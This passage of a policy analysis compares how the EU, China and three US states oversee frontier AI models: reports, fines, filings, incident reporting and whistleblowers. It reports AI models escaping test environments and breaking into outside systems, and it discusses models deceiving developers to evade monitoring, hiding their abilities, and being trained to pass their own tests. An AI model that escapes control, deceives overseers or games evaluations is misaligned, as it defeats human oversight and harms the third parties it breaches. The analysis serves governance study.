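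The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This prevents a developer from showing only the flattering answers from a test. It is harder to check whether the developer has left out an entire test, which was the problem for Milgrom's buyer.

A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office has the complete argument for its safety.

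The Code also requires a developer to have independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

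EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the explicit requirement to use outside testers comes from the Code, so Meta might argue that its own testers are enough.

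### From a suspicion to a withdrawal order

After the report is submitted, any further step is up to the regulator or its advisers. This applies, for example, to the earlier concern that a model might guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

The worry might come from the scientific panel, which consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appoints for two years at a time, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the relevant facts and give reasons. This duty to raise a specific concern is light, since the panel needs grounds for suspicion but not proof. The Commission may then use its powers or do nothing.

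The panel is outside the developer's company, so it could easily lack the facts it needs. The Act partly addresses this by letting the panel ask the Commission to request information for it. But the panel has to substantiate that request too, which may be difficult if the worrying results are in the developer's private files.

The AI Office can request information from a developer without first receiving an alert. Under Article 91, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers, but it need not name a danger or give grounds for suspecting one. The AI Office could ask for the results of every chemistry test the developer has run simply to check compliance with the Act, and the developer would have to provide them.

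The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a model can also complain to the Commission about its developer. The AI Office has opened a separate channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who saw a bad test result being hidden is probably a better source than another questionnaire sent to the engineer's employer.

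Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do this when the developer's answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the scientific panel has warned of a concrete risk. The AI Office must give its reasons when it requests access. The developer provides access, and the AI Office or its experts produce the evidence.

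Under the European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access to a model may include its weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train the next version to pass them.

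Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the text requires an evaluation for the milder order but not for the harsher one, though a court would probably expect comparable evidence for both. Another gap in the drafting is that the Commission can order compliance with the articles on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It has to enforce those duties through an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

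If the nerve-agent trial was small and the graders disagree, the Commission would struggle to show a substantiated concern, and the model would stay on sale. But the developer could not use the same inconclusive evidence to get the model out of the systemic-risk class, because doubt on that question counts against it. In effect, under the Act the developer bears the burden of persuasion on whether it must investigate, and the Commission bears it on whether to stop the model.

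A developer can settle the matter earlier by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case.

The procedural rules also let the Commission act faster in urgent cases. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. This is the closest the European system comes to a veto before release. Because the power requires an apparent infringement, it might not cover a developer that complied with the Act but still produced a dangerous model. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a blocked developer would probably argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature had not granted.

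### What a false answer costs

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation and disobeying an order. Christoph gives a 1% ceiling for violations involving information and access, but the current text has no lower tier. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

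Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, plus annexes, and can see the documents that the findings cite. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the offence to act. Each information request restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

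The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent, according to Christoph. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion last year, it would be €600 million. With the one-in-ten chance of detection assumed earlier, that developer's expected fine for hiding a flaw is at most €60 million, and a single release could be worth more than that. The fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, so for a company whose sales triple every year, it is only about 1% of current sales. The threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

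The Act does close the loophole Dye describes, in which a developer never looks for flaws. Article 55 requires the developer to test, so failing to test can itself be an infringement. The AI Office would still have to judge how much testing the developer should have done.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026.

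According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category defined by a system's purpose, until December 2027, or August 2028 in some cases. The package did not change the enforcement date for models. It also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many products that developers build on their own models, which adds to the office's workload.

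According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first choice is still "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, but it may use the formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of the requests seem to have had little to do with catastrophes. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal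 dialogues. The other, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, went to some of the leading developers.

Incidents from before the powers began were a harder test. In July, OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, with what ECO puts at more than 700 agents. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

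Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 November it sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

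The companies replied on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

American officials took Fable 5 offline in about a day. European officials have spent more than three months asking questions and have not yet made a formal accusation. Developers would much prefer the European procedure. Whether it is also better for the public depends on how often a danger can safely be left unaddressed for that long.

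### Does the Act cover testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers say this puts the summer's escapes outside the AI Office's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, have warned that the rules do not apply during development and leave Europeans unprotected.

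The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

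If the lawyers are right, the Act has much the same gap as the American order. A developer could run a dangerous model internally for months, and the AI Office would know about it from the notification but could do little about it. Incident reporting has a related weakness. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

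### Who pays for the investigation

The developer pays for its own tests. It also pays the outside evaluators who work on a model before release, because the Code leaves their appointment to the developer. After release, the Code requires the developer to give independent evaluators suitable access free of charge. If the Commission runs its own evaluation, the developer must provide access, and the Commission can specify the required connection speed.

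The Commission hires its own experts from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement is sensible, but few organisations can test a frontier model well, and many of those work with developers. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert.

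Developers pay no user fee under the Act's articles on these models, so European taxpayers fund the regulator's work, which is limited in scale. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and only a small unit oversees the models with systemic risk. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety.

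Money would not solve every problem of access. The New Indian Express reports that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. A developer might one day face a European fine for refusing access to a model and American criminal penalties for granting it, in which case a company based in San Francisco would probably choose to pay the fine.

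### Too late, too trusting or too heavy

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which campaign on AI safety, wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Computing power matters because the whole sequence starts with a developer's own count of its operations. The AI Office has the power to inspect, to fine and to hear from whistleblowers, but so far it has mostly sent letters. Virkkunen has admitted that the office learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A fine for a misleading answer does little to fix that lack of knowledge.

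The complaint about lateness is strongest for models whose developers publish the weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a recall order cannot retrieve the copies, and the AI Office may have received the full Model Report only that month. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a late order can still stop further use. The early notification and the dialogues give officials some chance to object before release, but only if they spot the problem while the developer is still working on the model.

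The EU also shelved its planned AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. Without the strict liability that Polinsky and Shavell considered, more depends on the AI Office reading the reports carefully.

Companies, by contrast, have mostly complained that the rules demand too much. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The EU delayed the obligations for high-risk systems but not those for models. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

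For the large developers, the cost of testing is a weak objection. Testing costs little compared with training, and signing the Code reduces the paperwork. The Act also does not impose the delay that makes an exacting reviewer expensive in Henry and Ottaviani's analysis. By contrast, the EU's chemicals rules generally bar companies from selling substances they have not registered.

A better objection is that developers do not know how much risk the Commission will accept. Each developer sets its own limit in its framework, and the Commission has not published one. A developer can therefore follow its framework exactly, release the model, and learn only from a withdrawal order that the Commission would have set a lower limit.

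## China's filing and security assessment of generative AI services

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public in mainland China must first complete a filing with the government. By contrast, an EU developer can submit its report on the day of launch, and members of the US Congress have only proposed requiring approval before release. The Chinese government has also published the dangers it is concerned about, the number of test questions and the pass marks, so officials don't have to identify a concern with a particular model before its developer must respond.

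### Who has to file

The duty comes from the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final text requires an assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could sway or organise large numbers of people.

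*企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, sorts companies by what they offer and to whom. A company that trains its own model and offers it to the public generally has to file, as does one that runs someone else's unfiled open-source model on its own servers under its own name. A company that only connects its app to a filed model has a lighter duty, called registration. One that uses AI only among its own staff generally has neither duty. Companies that retrain a filed model are harder to classify, because no public rule specifies how much retraining makes it a new model.

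The company submits its documents to the local cyberspace office, which handles registrations itself and forwards filings to the national regulator. 朱 and 吕 describe both procedures as steps to complete before launch. A service should therefore stay closed to the public while its submission is pending, indefinitely if officials never review it.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Six months earlier the totals were 868 and 530, so officials completed about two filings a day over that period.

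The rules apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how capable the model is. A public chatbot built on a weak model may have to file, while a frontier model that its developer uses only in the lab does not. The EU's computing threshold would cover the frontier model but not the chatbot.

### Thirty-one risks

Companies were to assess their own services and submit the report when they filed, under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The national standard that grew out of this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It appears in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Some of the companies subject to review helped draft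 the standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, and include inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation or endangering their health. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

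The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company samples it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters all the data. The assessors then manually review at least 4,000 random items of each medium (text, images, audio or video), of which at least 96% must be acceptable. They also scan at least 10% of the data with software, and at least 98% of what they scan must be acceptable. Finally, they look for licences, collection records and the consent of people whose personal information is in the data.

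To test the model's answers, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. It must also build a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 it should not refuse. The company must update all three banks at least once a month.

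Most of these numbers are in an appendix of "reference methods", although the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are also in the main text. A regulator could presumably accept other evidence, but a company in a hurry has little reason to offer any.

### One service passes and another fails

Suppose two companies assess text-only chatbots. Their results, which are invented, differ only in how readily the chatbots refuse.

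| Check | Minimum sample | Required result | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable | 97% | 97% |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable | 93% | 93% |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable | 94% | 94% |
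| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 96% | 99% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 4% | 6% |

The first chatbot meets every threshold. The second is better at refusing bad requests, but it refused 18 of the 300 harmless questions, and the limit is 15. The standard treats output safety as a single item and requires every result within it to meet its threshold, so the second chatbot is non-compliant on that item.

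This last threshold rules out the easiest way to pass, which is to refuse anything that sounds political. A general chatbot must answer some questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs.

The pass marks are averages, however, so a model can pass while failing completely on one risk. If a company builds the smallest permitted question bank, with 50 questions on terrorism, about 25 of the 1,000 sampled questions will be about terrorism. A model that answered all 25 badly would still score 92.6% if it answered 95% of the others acceptably. The refusal test is stricter, but a model could answer all of its roughly 12 terrorism questions and still pass if it answered no more than three of the other 288.

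### Who checks the answers

In terms of the four questions, publishing the list satisfies the duty to raise a specific concern for all applicants at once. The applicant bears the burdens of production and persuasion, though persuasion matters less where there are numerical thresholds, since a score of 89.9% fails. The remaining doubt is about individual answers, because somebody has to decide whether a paragraph harms the national image.

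Unlike the classified American tests, the pass marks are public, so a Chinese developer can measure itself against them long before it files.

The weakness is that the company writes its own test questions. The standard sets how many questions are needed and which risks they must cover, but not how difficult they must be. It also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model, without requiring the company to keep a separate set for the final assessment. A developer could therefore train its model on the same questions used to assess it, then report a high score.

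Officials can guard against that by asking the model their own questions, which requires only access to the service. The standard is meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators as well as companies, but it does not require applicants to hire an outside evaluator. Little is public about how many questions the cyberspace offices ask a model, how often they tell a company to improve it, or how long applicants wait. The regulator's notice gives the number of completed filings but not the number of refusals.

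The minimum human checking costs a large developer little. For a text-only service, people have to read 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses in the refusal tests. At a minute each, that takes about 93 hours, not counting the checks on licences and personal information. A long wait for approval would probably cost the developer far more than this checking.

After an important update, the company must assess the model again, but it can do so in-house. In September and October, the regulator recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. Developers update their models constantly, so they are probably releasing most new versions under old filings and relying on their own tests.

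### Inspections after launch

Some services reach the market without filing. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against AI abuses, and missing filings and registrations were among its first targets. 朱 and 吕 report that officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase, though that total includes other violations.

Companies that do file can still neglect their duties. In 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau inspected models and services that had already been filed or registered. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that more than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. One leading developer had left the training and vetting of its data labellers entirely to a contractor and knew nothing about either. The standard requires companies to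 train and assess their labellers, so a careful review of the filing should have caught this.

Neither Lianhe Zaobao nor IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) gives the number of companies inspected or how the police chose them. If inspectors went to the most suspicious companies first, the 60% figure overstates the problem. The bureau concluded that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. It also found that most operators focused on reducing wrong statements in their models' outputs but lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data.

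Known penalties under the Interim Measures and related laws can be mild. In April the regulator had local officials act against three services, including the popular video editor Jianying, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. The officials summoned the companies, ordered corrections, issued warnings and disciplined the people responsible, according to 許, in *未落實AI生成內容標識規定 國家網信辦處罰剪映、貓箱和即夢AI*. The national standard sets no penalty for a falsified assessment, but the police bureau warned that inspectors may use a company's written safety rules as evidence of mismanagement if the company cannot prove it has carried them out. This gives companies some reason to keep honest records.

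### Dangers outside the list

The list works well for harms that a reader can recognise from the text alone, such as an insult, an obscene story or a leaked home address. A sample of a thousand answers gives a fair idea of how often a model produces such text.

The standard has no separate entry for chemical or biological weapons. If a model guided an amateur through making a nerve agent, an assessor could count the answer as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but it would be one bad answer in a thousand, with the same weight as an insult about someone's home province. The assessment also does not measure whether the instructions would work, or how much help they would add to what the amateur could find elsewhere.

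Loss of control is not among the 31 risks either. The tests score a model's written answers to questions. They do not measure whether it would break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July. A developer that was still testing a model internally would also not yet have had to file.

Chinese officials do worry about these dangers, but they are addressing them through other rules. In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls for developers to get better at detecting and stopping bad behaviour. A mandatory safety standard for agents is in preparation. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the policy also provides for filing and product recalls in high-risk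 sectors such as healthcare.

A draft on research ethics from August 2025 would apply earlier, during development. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, researchers working on some highly autonomous decision-making systems would need a second review by experts after passing the first.

In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control. It also promised near-automatic permission for open-source releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This exception is large because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. The filing rules may not cover the use of these models abroad, since they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and anyone abroad can run a downloaded model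 without offering such a service.

### The promised law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on legislation to supervise AI from development through to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the plans include safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, covering data, computing power and applications. Companies would get a transition period, and regulators would review the rules regularly and change outdated ones. Wang also said that developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and that each sector would have a regulatory sandbox in which companies could experiment, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*.

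Officials had made similar promises before. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that a vice minister of justice spoke of comprehensive AI legislation in May. Tang's *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1* (2026) reported that the planning agency promised in July to speed up an AI law.

Standards that apply from development onward could cover models that developers use only internally, which the filing system excludes. Wang's outline leaves open whether a developer would have to show officials any evidence at that stage or could keep its own records until it was ready to launch.

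## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish an account of a frontier model's dangers before they release it. Release is the default because no official in these states has to approve the model, whereas in China a public chatbot has to wait until officials complete its filing. If a developer publishes nothing, the state can sue it for a penalty, but these laws do not take the model off the market.

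California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its main duties, publishing a safety framework and undergoing a yearly outside audit, begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What developers must publish

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

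A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. An attack on a power grid in which a hacker closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although fear of roughly that kind of attack was behind the suspension of Fable 5.

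The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though apparently it need not involve any. The developer publishes these summaries on its website, often inside the system card that it would have published anyway, whereas the EU's Model Report goes to a regulator.

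Under SB 53, the developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not assign anyone to check the redactions.

California's law also covers models that developers use internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. California therefore gets some information about internal use, which the EU's Act may not cover.

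New York's law is now close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but said it lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature then amended it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires somewhat more detail in the framework and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses much of the same wording and adds the audit requirement.

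| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
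| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Charge on large developers for the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |

### An accident that may not count as an incident

California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer gains less than it would in California by prolonging its internal inquiry.

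The three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, and that definition matters more than the deadlines. Three of its four categories require serious harm: a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, a loss of control that leads to injury or death, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

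OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), accessed five customer datasets. Nobody reported injuries or damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category could plausibly apply. Because the models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI could argue that the exclusion for tests designed to elicit the behavior applies. The state could reply that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk that the category requires. The law was written to collect early warnings, but it may not have required OpenAI to report this incident.

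### What the state must prove

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Suppose a large developer's framework promises that two outside chemists will examine any model above a certain capability threshold, and the developer releases such a model without asking them. In a civil suit, the attorney general must show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the promise and that the company broke it, but does not have to show that the model was dangerous. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

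A violation of the ban on false statements is harder to prove. The statement must be materially false or misleading, and it must concern catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk or whether the developer follows its framework. The ban does not apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that ran a weak but conventional test and honestly reported finding nothing would probably not violate the ban. The statutes do not specify which side must prove good faith.

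All three laws forbid every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the sections that set the million-dollar penalties mention only large developers. A developer with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue could lie about that risk without facing those penalties.

An attorney general must learn of a breach before bringing a case. Anyone can compare a developer's framework with its transparency report and complain. Incident reports are another source, though in California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on. Illinois developers must send theirs to the attorney general as well. An attorney general who suspects a breach can subpoena documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also building his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament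 de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

### Employees who have seen the tests

An employee is often the only person outside management who knows about a bad result. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they raise a specific concern with the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require these employees to report anything, but they have the facts, unlike the American official or European panel member who must work from outside.

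Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets employees submit reports anonymously. They must update the employee monthly on what the company has done about the report, and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, except that no report goes to anyone accused in it.

Under SB 53, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but only the attorney general can sue over other breaches, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The employee must show that their report more likely than not contributed to, for example, a dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is the heaviest burden of persuasion that SB 53 places on a developer, and the law never requires a developer to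 persuade anyone that a model is safe.

Other staff have narrower protection. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for people who work at AI companies, point out that an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of the law. A salesperson who reports that the company lied about a test is therefore protected. But releasing a dangerous model does not in itself breach SB 53, so an engineer outside the safety team who thinks a model is dangerous, but that the company followed its framework, seems to be protected by neither law.

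The Illinois law copies most of California's whistleblower section but leaves out the rule on the burden of proof, so a dismissed employee would presumably rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February, OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) for a new coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety plan. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken that plan, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The plan calls for special safeguards to stop such models from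 deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

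Under the Midas Project's reading, the model's autonomy is irrelevant and the attorney general might prove most of the case from OpenAI's own publications, whereas under OpenAI's reading someone has to find out what the model could do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That argument would be strong if OpenAI had the burden of persuasion, but in a suit under SB 53 the attorney general would presumably have it, so doubt about the model's autonomy would help OpenAI.

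OpenAI could perhaps have avoided the dispute by changing its framework. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, so a company might lawfully loosen a commitment, release a model and publish the change afterwards. It still could not mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime. A developer that wants to limit its legal risk also has reason to make vague promises. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained that the law requires little more than that a company choose its own plan and be honest about following it.

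The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no penalty over the model.

### California's lawsuit over the break-in

California used older laws to respond to the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office also invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

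California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state's main claims are that the company created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem since July.

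The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000, though the state could well count violations another way. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. These remedies could cost far more than SB 53's penalties.

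### Thirteen minutes of revenue

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At that rate, its revenue equals SB 53's maximum penalty in about 13 minutes and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois in about 40 minutes. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. OpenAI would take in $30 million in less than seven hours.

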